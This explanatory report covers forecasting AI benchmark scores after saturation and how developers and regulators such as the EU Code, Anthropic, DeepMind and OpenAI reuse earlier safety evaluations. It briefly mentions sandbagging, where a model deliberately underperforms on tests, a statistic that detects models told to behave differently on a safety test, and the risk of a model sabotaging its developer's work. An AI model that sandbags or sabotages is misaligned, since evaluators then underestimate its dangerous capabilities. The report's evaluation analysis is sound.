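The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, scored about 20%, and Vahdati and colleagues found no result above 20% until 2024. That year the best competition entry reached about 55%. Late in the year, about five years after the test came out, OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5%, at a cost of $4,500 per task. A straight line through the scores from before 2024 would have put success decades away.

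Models reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 much sooner than on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% within a year of the test's release, and Opus 5 passed 85% after 16 months. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months with the Standard harness, and to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as an example of stagnation that ended with a new approach, which was to have models reason at length before answering instead of only training them on more text. No one could have predicted from ARC-AGI-1 scores when this approach would work. Once it did, it helped with ARC-AGI-2 straight away, so far more capable models were already on the way when the much harder test was released.

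Experts who had studied the tests closely also misjudged the timing. In March 2026 Vahdati and colleagues wrote, correctly at the time, that interactive learning was unsolved and that no current architecture could explore nearly as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they finished a game. In September it reported that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, had used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

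The survey also presents a misleading trend by combining the best scores on each test, which came from different systems. It describes performance as falling from 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 to 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two scores belong to Opus 4.6, but the third belongs to StochasticGoose, a system that learned to play the games by trial and error and was tested on an early preview with six games. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on the full version of ARC-AGI-3, a steeper drop than the survey's trend suggests.

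### When the test is at fault

If a model does worse than expected on a successor, the new test may contain errors. Errors in FrontierMath, for example, lowered scores. Such errors are less likely in ARC-AGI-3, because at least two people had to finish each game before the foundation accepted it, and software checked that random moves almost never won.

Errors in the retired test can be just as misleading. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a reported problem in a real software project and runs automatic tests on its solution. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the projects in training.

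According to The Decoder, OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark). If those tests accepted only the solution their writers had in mind, a perfect programmer who had never seen the projects would score about 84%.

Memorised solutions and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the original solution can reproduce the answer a badly written test accepts. Suppose model A can solve 90% of the tasks and was not trained on the projects, while model B can solve 80% but has memorised the expected solution for every faulty task. A would score about 75% on SWE-bench Verified and B about 83%. On a successor of the same difficulty with sound tests and new projects, A would score 90% and B 80%, a reversal that someone who trusted the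 old ranking would wrongly blame on the new test.

This example is extreme, since B is unlikely to have memorised all those solutions. But an authority comparing old and new scores would have to check both tests for errors before deciding what a mismatch meant.

### Successors that test something else

Old scores may predict even less in future, because designers of new benchmarks are moving away from the old formats. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the classic format is obsolete. That format was a written question with an easily marked answer, which a human expert can solve in a few hours and a model can't. Epoch thinks a new benchmark has to drop at least one of these features. It could use pictures, set much longer tasks, include work that only people can judge, or go beyond what human experts can do.

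In one test with pictures, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models in which step of the instructions each part first appeared. The best models scored about 40%, though Epoch roughly estimates that a person can do the task in well under half an hour. No one would have predicted such low scores from the years of rising scores on written science questions.

Each of these changes affects what the test measures as well as how hard it is. ARC-AGI-2 mainly made the puzzles harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and models kept the same ranking. ARC-AGI-3 changed the kind of task, and models with nearly identical scores on the older test ended up 60 points apart.

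Epoch's last suggestion is to test models on unsolved problems. Its collection *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer, with a computer program to check any proposed solution. Most models will probably solve none of them and tie at zero, which would leave few differences in score to predict. Epoch accepts that such a test may not produce a simple percentage and suggests treating each problem as a case study.

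## Statistical forecasts of scores on harder AI tests

Only nine systems had scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, too few to reliably forecast a tenth system's score. Forecasters can use far more evidence if they combine dozens of benchmarks, including pairs for which hardly any model has both scores.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores come in, does this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model one number for its ability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and one for its slope. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles can have ratings just as players do. The formula is

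predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise sharply once models reach the tasks' level if the tasks are all about equally hard, but slowly if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

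The abilities in this table are Ho and colleagues' estimates, but the two benchmarks are invented. The old benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a slope of 4, and its successor has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 5.

| Model | Ability | Old benchmark | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 60% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 87% | 7% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 96% | 25% |
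| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 68% |

GPT-5 leads o1 by only 3 points on the old benchmark but by 43 points on the successor. The ceiling explanation for the ARC-AGI-3 results relies on small gaps on an old test becoming large ones on its replacement.

Running the formula backwards gives a forecast of the successor score for a model that has been tested only on the old benchmark. An old score of 96% implies an ability of about 2.29 and a successor score of 26%. An old score of 94% would give a forecast of 17%, and 98% would give 47%. A two-point difference on the old benchmark could easily come from luck or a few faulty questions. The forecast is much steadier if the model has also been tested on benchmarks where it scores nearer 50%, which is the main advantage of combining many benchmarks.

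### Why the benchmarks need models in common

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their software starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and real scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

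The scale has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. It also has no natural unit. The researchers therefore fix the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning benchmark, at 0 and its slope at 1.

Suppose one group of models averages 80% on benchmark A, another group averages 40% on benchmark B, and no model has taken both. Either the first group is better or A is easier, but it is impossible to tell which from these scores alone. If a model from the first group then also scores about 40% on B, the two groups are probably about equally able and B is the harder test. Two benchmarks with no models in common can also be compared through a third that shares some models with each, though errors can build up along a chain of such comparisons.

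Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores because these models do little to connect the benchmarks. Changing this limit had little effect on most models' estimated abilities, but loosening it gave more models implausible estimates.

### How well the index predicts

In one test, the researchers repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% made hardly any difference.

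Predicting a hidden score is easier than forecasting scores on a successor, because the model and the benchmark usually had other scores in the data. Nobody knows the difficulty or slope of a brand-new benchmark. Predicting a hidden score is like guessing how Dora would have done on a test that hundreds of other electricians have already taken.

A better check uses METR's time horizons, which are not among the index's 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from ability, then tested it on the other 40%, where it explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a science test, explained 75% on its own, and the median among the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models, a figure that high can easily occur by chance.

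The fitted line is horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58). The table compares the horizons this formula gives for five models with those from METR's first task suite.

| Model | Ability | Horizon from the formula (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 |
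| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 |

Some of these models were probably used to fit the line, so the table isn't an independent test. Even so, the formula's predictions are too low by a third for one Claude model and by half for the other, and too high for the two recent OpenAI models. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the benchmark scores. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a single number for general ability will probably underestimate how well a model that is especially good at coding does on them.

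The same data allow a rough check of whether developers prepared their models for particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared abilities estimated from benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with abilities estimated from other recent benchmarks. Estimates from the publicised benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant. It is also an average over all models, so it could hide larger differences for a few models that were heavily prepared.

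### New benchmarks on which every model fails

Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them. Scores near zero fit many combinations of difficulty and slope.

Suppose the best model has an ability of 2.65 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. That score would fit a benchmark with a difficulty of 3.62 and a slope of 4, or one with a difficulty of 3.14 and a slope of 8. A slightly weaker model, with an ability of 2.5, would score 1.1% in the first case and 0.6% in the second. Telling those two scores apart would take thousands of questions.

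The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year in Ho and colleagues' data. At that rate, the best model a year later would have an ability of 3.2 and would score 16% on the new benchmark in the first case and 62% in the second. The sudden jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores may have been hard to foresee partly for this reason.

The rate of progress can change too. Ho and colleagues report that extrapolating the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived at that time.

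### Filling in a model's missing scores

Earlier forecasters mostly started from the amount of compute used to train a model. In 2024, David Owen found that this predicted benchmark scores moderately well. The same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a handful of underlying abilities accounted for much of the variation in scores, and they used those abilities to predict performance on selected other tasks. Within some model families, the abilities grew steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

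Microsoft researchers Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict scores without using training compute in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Their method, BenchPress, gives each model two numbers instead of one, and each benchmark two matching weights. It converts scores to log-odds, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, and adjusts the models' numbers and the benchmarks' weights in turn until the predictions fit the known scores.

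Half of the predictions of hidden scores were within 4.6 points of the actual score. In a more realistic test, the researchers predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release plus five of the model's own scores. The median error was only slightly higher, at 4.83 points. The researchers note that a different harness can shift a score by more than 5 points, so part of that error is noise that no method could remove.

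These figures are much lower than the index's 10 points, but they aren't directly comparable, because a median doesn't reflect the size of the largest errors and the two studies used different data. If the index's errors followed a bell curve, their median would be 6.7 points.

BenchPress therefore works well for estimating a new model's score on an established benchmark. It can't do this for a new benchmark, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos included only benchmarks with scores from at least eight of their models. They also warn against skipping predictable benchmarks, because the results can show where a model fails and whether the questions may have been in its training data.

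When no model has taken a new test, a forecaster has little evidence except the test's description. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) gives a language model a redacted description of the task and setup and asks it to predict the score and rate its confidence.

### Judging how a model solved the easy questions

When two models both get a perfect score, one may have worked efficiently while the other tried many wrong approaches first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, examines whether transcripts of correct answers can predict ability on harder questions.

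The researchers recreated past moments when the available questions had become too easy. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used the seven or eight models from one half-year as references to predict the performance of eight models from the next. They counted a question as easy if the three strongest reference models had all solved it, and hard otherwise.

Each prediction method had to predict the new model's ability on the hard questions using only transcripts of easy questions that the model had answered correctly, so the method couldn't use the number of mistakes. The researchers measured that ability separately with an item response model, a type of statistical model that includes the Rasch model.

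They compared four methods:

- Text features: simple properties such as length and writing style.
- Embeddings: a list of numbers that represents the content of the transcript.
- Absolute scoring: a language model grades one transcript at a time.
- Pairwise judging: a language model compares transcripts from two models.

The researchers used the reference models' known abilities to convert each method's output into an ability estimate. The baseline estimate for every new model was the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the average squared error for 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026.

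| Subject | Baseline | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Maths | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All subjects | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3. In ability units, the typical error fell from 1.17 to 0.51. If the units work as in the Rasch model, an error of 0.51 would mean predicting a 50% chance of solving a question when the real chance is 62%. With an error of 1.17, the real chance would be 76%.

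Pairwise judging had the lowest error in every subject, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The significance test also accounted for how much the predictions depended on the choice of reference models.

#### A weak rival

The saturated scores alone don't show how new models differ, and the baseline reflects that fairly. But it assumes that new models are no better than those from the previous half-year, which no informed forecaster would expect.

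Suppose new models are on average 1 unit better than the previous group and vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 0.6. The baseline's squared error would be 1² + 0.6², or 1.36. A forecaster who read no transcripts but correctly added 1 unit for half a year's progress would have a squared error of 0.36. Pairwise judging, at 0.26, would still be better, but by much less than a factor of 5.3. These numbers are invented, and real forecasters wouldn't know the average gain so exactly, but a simple trend forecast would still provide a much stricter test than the baseline.

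Some evidence suggests that the judges detected real improvement. Their errors did not grow as new models surpassed the strongest reference model by wider margins, while the other methods' errors did.

#### What the judges need to see

The judges relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. When the researchers hid it, their squared error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. In maths it rose from 0.31 to 0.51, though that increase could be due to chance. Hiding the models' use of tools roughly quadrupled the error in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding.

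This is a practical problem because companies often keep their best models' reasoning private. The researchers tested pairwise judging on coding for six such models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their reasoning hidden. It beat the baseline for all six. This result is encouraging, but coding was already the method's best subject, and the baseline was the same weak one as before.

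#### The first reasoning models

The method was less reliable in earlier periods. In science and maths, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. One of those failures was in maths in early 2026, which is part of the period used for the main result.

The predictions were worst for the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 predicted the maths ability of eight new models, five of which were reasoning models. They underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, which gave an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other three.

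An error of 2.5 units on the Rasch scale means that a model expected to solve 20% of a set of equally hard problems, based on the judges' estimate, would actually solve about 75%. An evaluator who used this estimate to decide whether a model needed stricter safeguards would have underestimated the model's ability, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

The longer transcripts may have misled the judges, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the error was still 3.37 with the reasoning removed. There were so few models that the improvement could be chance.

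### Few test takers, many of them related

Item response models come from human testing, where thousands of people may take the same test. AI researchers usually have far more questions but only dozens or hundreds of AI models to test.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested estimation methods on results simulated under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six real benchmarks. This let them check the estimates against known true abilities. Some standard methods became unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and inaccurate estimates for individual questions when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

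Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using real data from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. If every model above a certain ability passes a question and every model below it fails, the best-fitting slope is infinite. This can easily happen by chance when there are few models.

The researchers therefore split the models in half and fitted each half separately. They picked the 25 questions that separated models most sharply in the first half. On the benchmark AdvBench, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness in the second half. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%, so a forecaster can use such assumptions to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

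A single benchmark with few recorded scores can also distort predictions for many others. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) describes a trial in which one of the tasks used for prediction had only two earlier scores. A new model scored 15 standard deviations above the mean of those two, and one common method's error was twice that of the study's own method.

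AI models are also less independent of one another than human candidates are. Developers release several sizes and versions of a model, and train some models on the output of others. Closely related models may share the same strengths, so a forecaster learns less about the next family from ten results in one family than from ten results of unrelated models.

### More than one ability

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single "safety ability" explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight benchmarks and fitted the data poorly. Three abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context.

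Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so either would predict the other well. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Strictness in refusing requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so scores on a retired refusal test would be of very little use in predicting scores on a successor that tested truthfulness.

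Scores on capability benchmarks correlate much more strongly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that the same models had taken. But as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes, tests correlate when their questions vary enough in difficulty to separate the test takers, and the correlation is weaker among the strongest models because their abilities span a narrow range (range restriction). Ho and colleagues' top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other. With gaps that small, strength in coding or weakness with images can change the order.

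The meaning of "ability" depends on the statistical model. According to *Position* (2025), two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on different questions. Suppose a test has ten questions of difficulty 0, five with a slope of 2 and five with a slope of 0.5. If model A solves only the first five and model B only the other five, both score 50%, but the best-fitting ability is about 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. A's higher estimate is reasonable if the steep questions measure skill better, but it is a mistake if they are steep only because one family of models happened to see them in training.

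### Questions whose difficulty changes

All these forecasts assume that the relative difficulty of questions and benchmarks stays about the same from one generation of models to the next. New methods can break this assumption. For example, long multiplication is hard for a model that must answer at once but trivial for one that can run a program, while a question about a photograph may be equally hard for both. If an evaluator keeps the difficulty estimates based on the first model, the second model's success at multiplication will inflate the forecast of its score on photograph questions.

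A new harness can have the same effect because, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, performance on long tasks with tools depends as much on the harness as on the model.

An evaluator can look for warning signs in the pattern of a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a statistic that flags a model if it fails easy questions while passing hard ones. It detected at least 80% of the cases in which they had instructed models to behave differently on part of a safety test, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. The statistic might also flag a new kind of model, because its successes wouldn't match the order of difficulty seen in older models. But the check can't work on a model that solves every question on a saturated benchmark, because it needs some wrong answers.

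## How AI developers and regulators reuse earlier safety evaluations

Statistical forecasts come with a margin of error, but a developer about to release a model must decide whether the safety tests it has already run are good enough or whether it has to run new ones, which can take weeks.

Developers reuse old results in two ways. In a carry-over between tests, a model's result on a retired test counts in place of the same model's result on the replacement. In a carry-over between models, the evaluation of one model counts for the next. The two often happen together, because the test that last year's model passed may be out of date by the time this year's model is ready.

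### Why failing an easy test is more informative than passing it

Some safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as how well a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, so a low score is reassuring. Suppose a retired test has textbook questions about viruses, and its harder replacement has questions about how to rescue failed experiments. A model that can't answer the textbook questions will probably fail the replacement too, but a model that gets 98% of them right could do well or badly on it.

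In the earlier example, where the new test was harder, 38% of those who passed the retired test also passed the new one. By the same calculation, 2% of those who failed the retired test would pass the new one.

A low score is good evidence of limited ability only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI tripled one model's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings, so an evaluator who tests a model with poor tools or settings can badly underestimate it. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Errors in the test can also lower scores, as they did on FrontierMath.

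The harder test must also require the skills that the easier one measures. A model that fails a chemistry quiz might still complete a practical task by searching the scientific literature.

Tests of refusal and good conduct work the other way round, because a high score is the reassuring result. A model that complies with crude requests for bomb-making instructions will almost certainly comply with disguised ones, but a model that refuses every crude request may still comply when someone spreads the request over ten innocent-looking messages.

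| Type of test | Low score on an easy test | High score on an easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | good evidence that the model would fail a harder test | leaves the harder test open |
| Refusal or good conduct | good evidence that the model would misbehave on a harder test | leaves the harder test open |

Developers and regulators can therefore use old capability results to clear a model. They can use old conduct results to reject a model but rarely to clear one, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't change this. If a model refuses all 500 requests in a set, its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.6%. With 5,000 requests that limit falls to 0.06%, but neither figure applies to disguised requests.

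### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available with commentary as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

The Code lets a developer skip some requirements for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one it has chosen as a *safe reference model*. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or the developer must have completed a full risk assessment of it, found the risks acceptable, and reported the assessment to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code presumes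 that a company knows its own models well.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, under these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- On lightweight benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
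- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other grounds for thinking that it is higher.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need an independent outside evaluation of that risk before release. Its developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the updates it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months.

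The requirements that the Code waives are mostly for outside scrutiny. The developer must still assess the model and explain to the AI Office why the comparison with the reference model is justified.

The clause is easiest to defend when the reference model is the stronger of the two. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. The company can use Opus as the reference model for Sonnet if it can show that Opus is safe and it gives Sonnet similar safeguards.

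#### What the lightweight benchmarks can miss

Lightweight benchmarks are quick to run, but two models with equal scores near the maximum may not be equally capable. The Code requires the benchmarks to be "at least state-of-the-art", which should exclude saturated ones, but it doesn't specify how far below the maximum the scores must be.

Small benchmarks can also fail to show that a new model is more capable than the reference model. Suppose the reference model gets 40 of 100 questions right and the new model gets 50. The gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, so a developer could call it statistically insignificant, even though a real 10-point rise might matter a great deal. To show that two models are equally capable, the developer needs a test large enough to detect a difference that matters.

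The Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, so a noisy test should make it harder to qualify. Developers may struggle to calculate that margin from published benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety evaluation, cites an earlier review in which only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

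As with the FDA's laboratory instruments, small increases could accumulate if a developer compares each model only with the one before it. The Code is unclear about whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can serve as the reference for the next. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, but another passage describes similarly safe models as having parts of it waived or reduced. This suggests that such a model couldn't serve as a reference, though a developer might argue that the model had completed every part that applied to it.

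If a reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped. In the meantime, the second model can stay on the market without the outside evaluation.

#### When a better test comes along

The Code also requires a developer to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Such grounds include new tools, further training, serious incidents and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A harder successor test could therefore require a developer to revisit an old assessment even if the model hasn't changed.

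Under the Code, developers must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set safety margins. A developer could meet this requirement by checking how often models it had cleared on an old test later showed the dangerous capability on a new one.

### When developers test again

The three leading US developers each have their own rules. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a report every three to six months on the risks of all the company's publicly available models. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

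Anthropic must analyse a new model's risks at release if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public. Otherwise, Anthropic can wait until its next report. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misbehaviour or automated research.

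The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. Each published analysis also raises the level against which Anthropic compares the next model, so a series of modest improvements might never trigger a separate analysis. The regular reports limit this problem because they cover every public model within about six months.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to the public. It assesses a later version again only if it believes that the version's meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model safe.

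Google DeepMind decides whether a new model version needs a full safety assessment by looking at the version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and it may also run shortened tests for dangerous capabilities. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so the comparison includes small gains accumulated over several versions.

Under the framework, the company also sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that models reach the alert first. If the critical level corresponded to 60% on some test and models typically gained 15 points between assessments, an alert at 45% would give just enough warning. A sudden jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3 would take a model past both thresholds between assessments, and the alert would come too late.

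*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the framework, considers the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. That reliance affects the reuse of earlier evaluations, because the company that wants to avoid a new assessment also decides whether the model has changed enough to need one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new or updated releases that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability level whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. These include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release publicly, smaller updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and changes in how people can use a model, such as letting customers train it further, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. An update without such a change can rely on the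 earlier reports.

The Decoder describes OpenAI's evaluations as automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained their foundation.

| Rule | What requires a new assessment | What an earlier assessment can cover |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | a new model's release, a material change, or six months for the most capable models | outside evaluation of a similarly safe or safer model |
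| Anthropic | the regular report, or a significantly more capable model | a new model that isn't significantly more capable, until the next report |
| Google DeepMind | the first public release of a new frontier model, or a material gain that could undermine the safety case | later versions without such a gain |
| OpenAI | a frontier model's release, or a change that makes existing reports inapplicable | updates to which existing reports still apply |

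These rules are closest to the FDA's shown equivalence, one of the four justifications that regulators use elsewhere, because they depend on a comparison with something already assessed. But the FDA policy requires a company to set its criteria before it collects data, and the EU clause doesn't explicitly require this for the lightweight benchmarks. Fairness to a year group has no real counterpart, since repeating an evaluation takes the developer time but isn't unfair to the model. Overlapping content is part of the justification when a developer groups similar models together. None of the four rules relies on converting scores by calculation, so regulators avoid the problem they had with carmakers' data, but developers still choose the reference model and run the comparison themselves.

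### Safety tests that developers have replaced

OpenAI's standard tests of whether models refuse forbidden requests had little room left to show improvement, so in 2025 it introduced a harder set called Production Benchmarks. These tests resemble real conversations with users and concentrate on cases that existing models had not handled well. In the GPT-5 system card (OpenAI's report on the new model's abilities and risks), models with nearly perfect scores on the standard tests did noticeably worse on parts of the new set.

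This pattern is expected when a conduct test becomes harder, and it doesn't mean the models had become less safe. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases for the new set, so it cautions that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use.

Building a test from an earlier model's failures also makes later models look better. Suppose a model handles 9,800 of 10,000 conversations well, and its developer builds a new test from the 200 failures. The model scores 0% on that test, while a successor that also fails 2% of conversations, but at random, would score about 98% without being any safer overall. A developer can avoid this by adding failures from several models, or by checking both models on conversations chosen without regard to either model's answers.

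Anthropic had used automated tests to show that its models fell short of a level of autonomy that would require stricter safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the top of those tests, so they could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic replaced them by asking 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and they said it could not.

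The researchers' opinion is worth having because they knew the work and had used the model. But there were few of them, and they were judging their own company's product. Even if they had been a random sample, 16 "no" answers would be compatible with about 17% of researchers answering "yes".

The current version of Anthropic's policy uses a different threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI makes about two years' normal progress in one year for reasons probably related to automation. For example, if the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet the second condition.

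These measures can't be converted into one another because the old tests scored performance on set tasks, the survey collected opinions, and the new threshold partly concerns the speed of a whole field. An old score well below the limit was evidence that the model couldn't do the work, but a maximum score on the old tests doesn't help estimate how close a model is to doubling the pace of progress.

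### Whether tests can still rule out dangerous capabilities

To justify a release by showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, developers need tests that the model fails, and such tests are becoming scarce.

Opus 4.6 completed more than 80% of the tasks in METR's suite, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of about 60 hours. If a safety rule required stricter safeguards at 40 hours, a normal working week, the estimate would be well below the threshold, but METR couldn't rule out that the model was above it.

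Harder tests would help, but tests with longer tasks take longer to build. If METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each and had two experts complete every task, the timing alone would take 3,200 hours and cost nearly $1 million at $300 an hour. If developers saturate the new tests as quickly as the old ones, then by mid-2027 benchmarks from 2026 or earlier may be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in the best models.

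One reply to this argument is that $1 million is not much for a company that spends far more on training a model. The delay is harder to avoid, because a test that takes a year to build may be saturated soon after it is ready.

Researchers can also run *uplift studies*, which compare how well people complete a task with and without AI. These come closer to measuring real danger than a benchmark does, but a study of biological work can take months. By then, the developer may have released a stronger model and would need to apply the old model's results to it. Uplift methods can also need replacing. METR has had to consider alternatives to its earlier method of measuring how much AI speeds up programmers.

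Models are unlikely to reach the maximum score soon on tests made of unsolved problems. Each problem works only once, though, because later models may have been trained on its published solution. An evaluator could compare several generations of models fairly by giving them all a new batch of problems on the same day, but the results would not show how a model released next year would do.

Evaluators can also learn more from easy tests by reading how a model solved them, an approach that had some success in the study of transcripts. Outside auditors with access to a company's internal information could use evidence that benchmarks miss, but such auditing is still new and requires the public to trust the auditors.

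A more fundamental reply is that the lack of reassuring results may correctly reflect what the models can do. If models are acquiring dangerous capabilities, no valid test will show that they lack them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on new evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company was right not to treat an inconclusive result as a pass, whatever Astra's actual capabilities were.

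Once developers can't rule out a capability, they have to show that their safeguards will prevent its misuse. Anthropic expects a similar change in how it assesses the risk that a model sabotages its developer's work. The argument for safety may at first rely mostly on what the model can't do, and later require monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the model behaves.

This change makes old results less useful, because developers come to depend more on conduct tests, whose reassuring results carry over worst.

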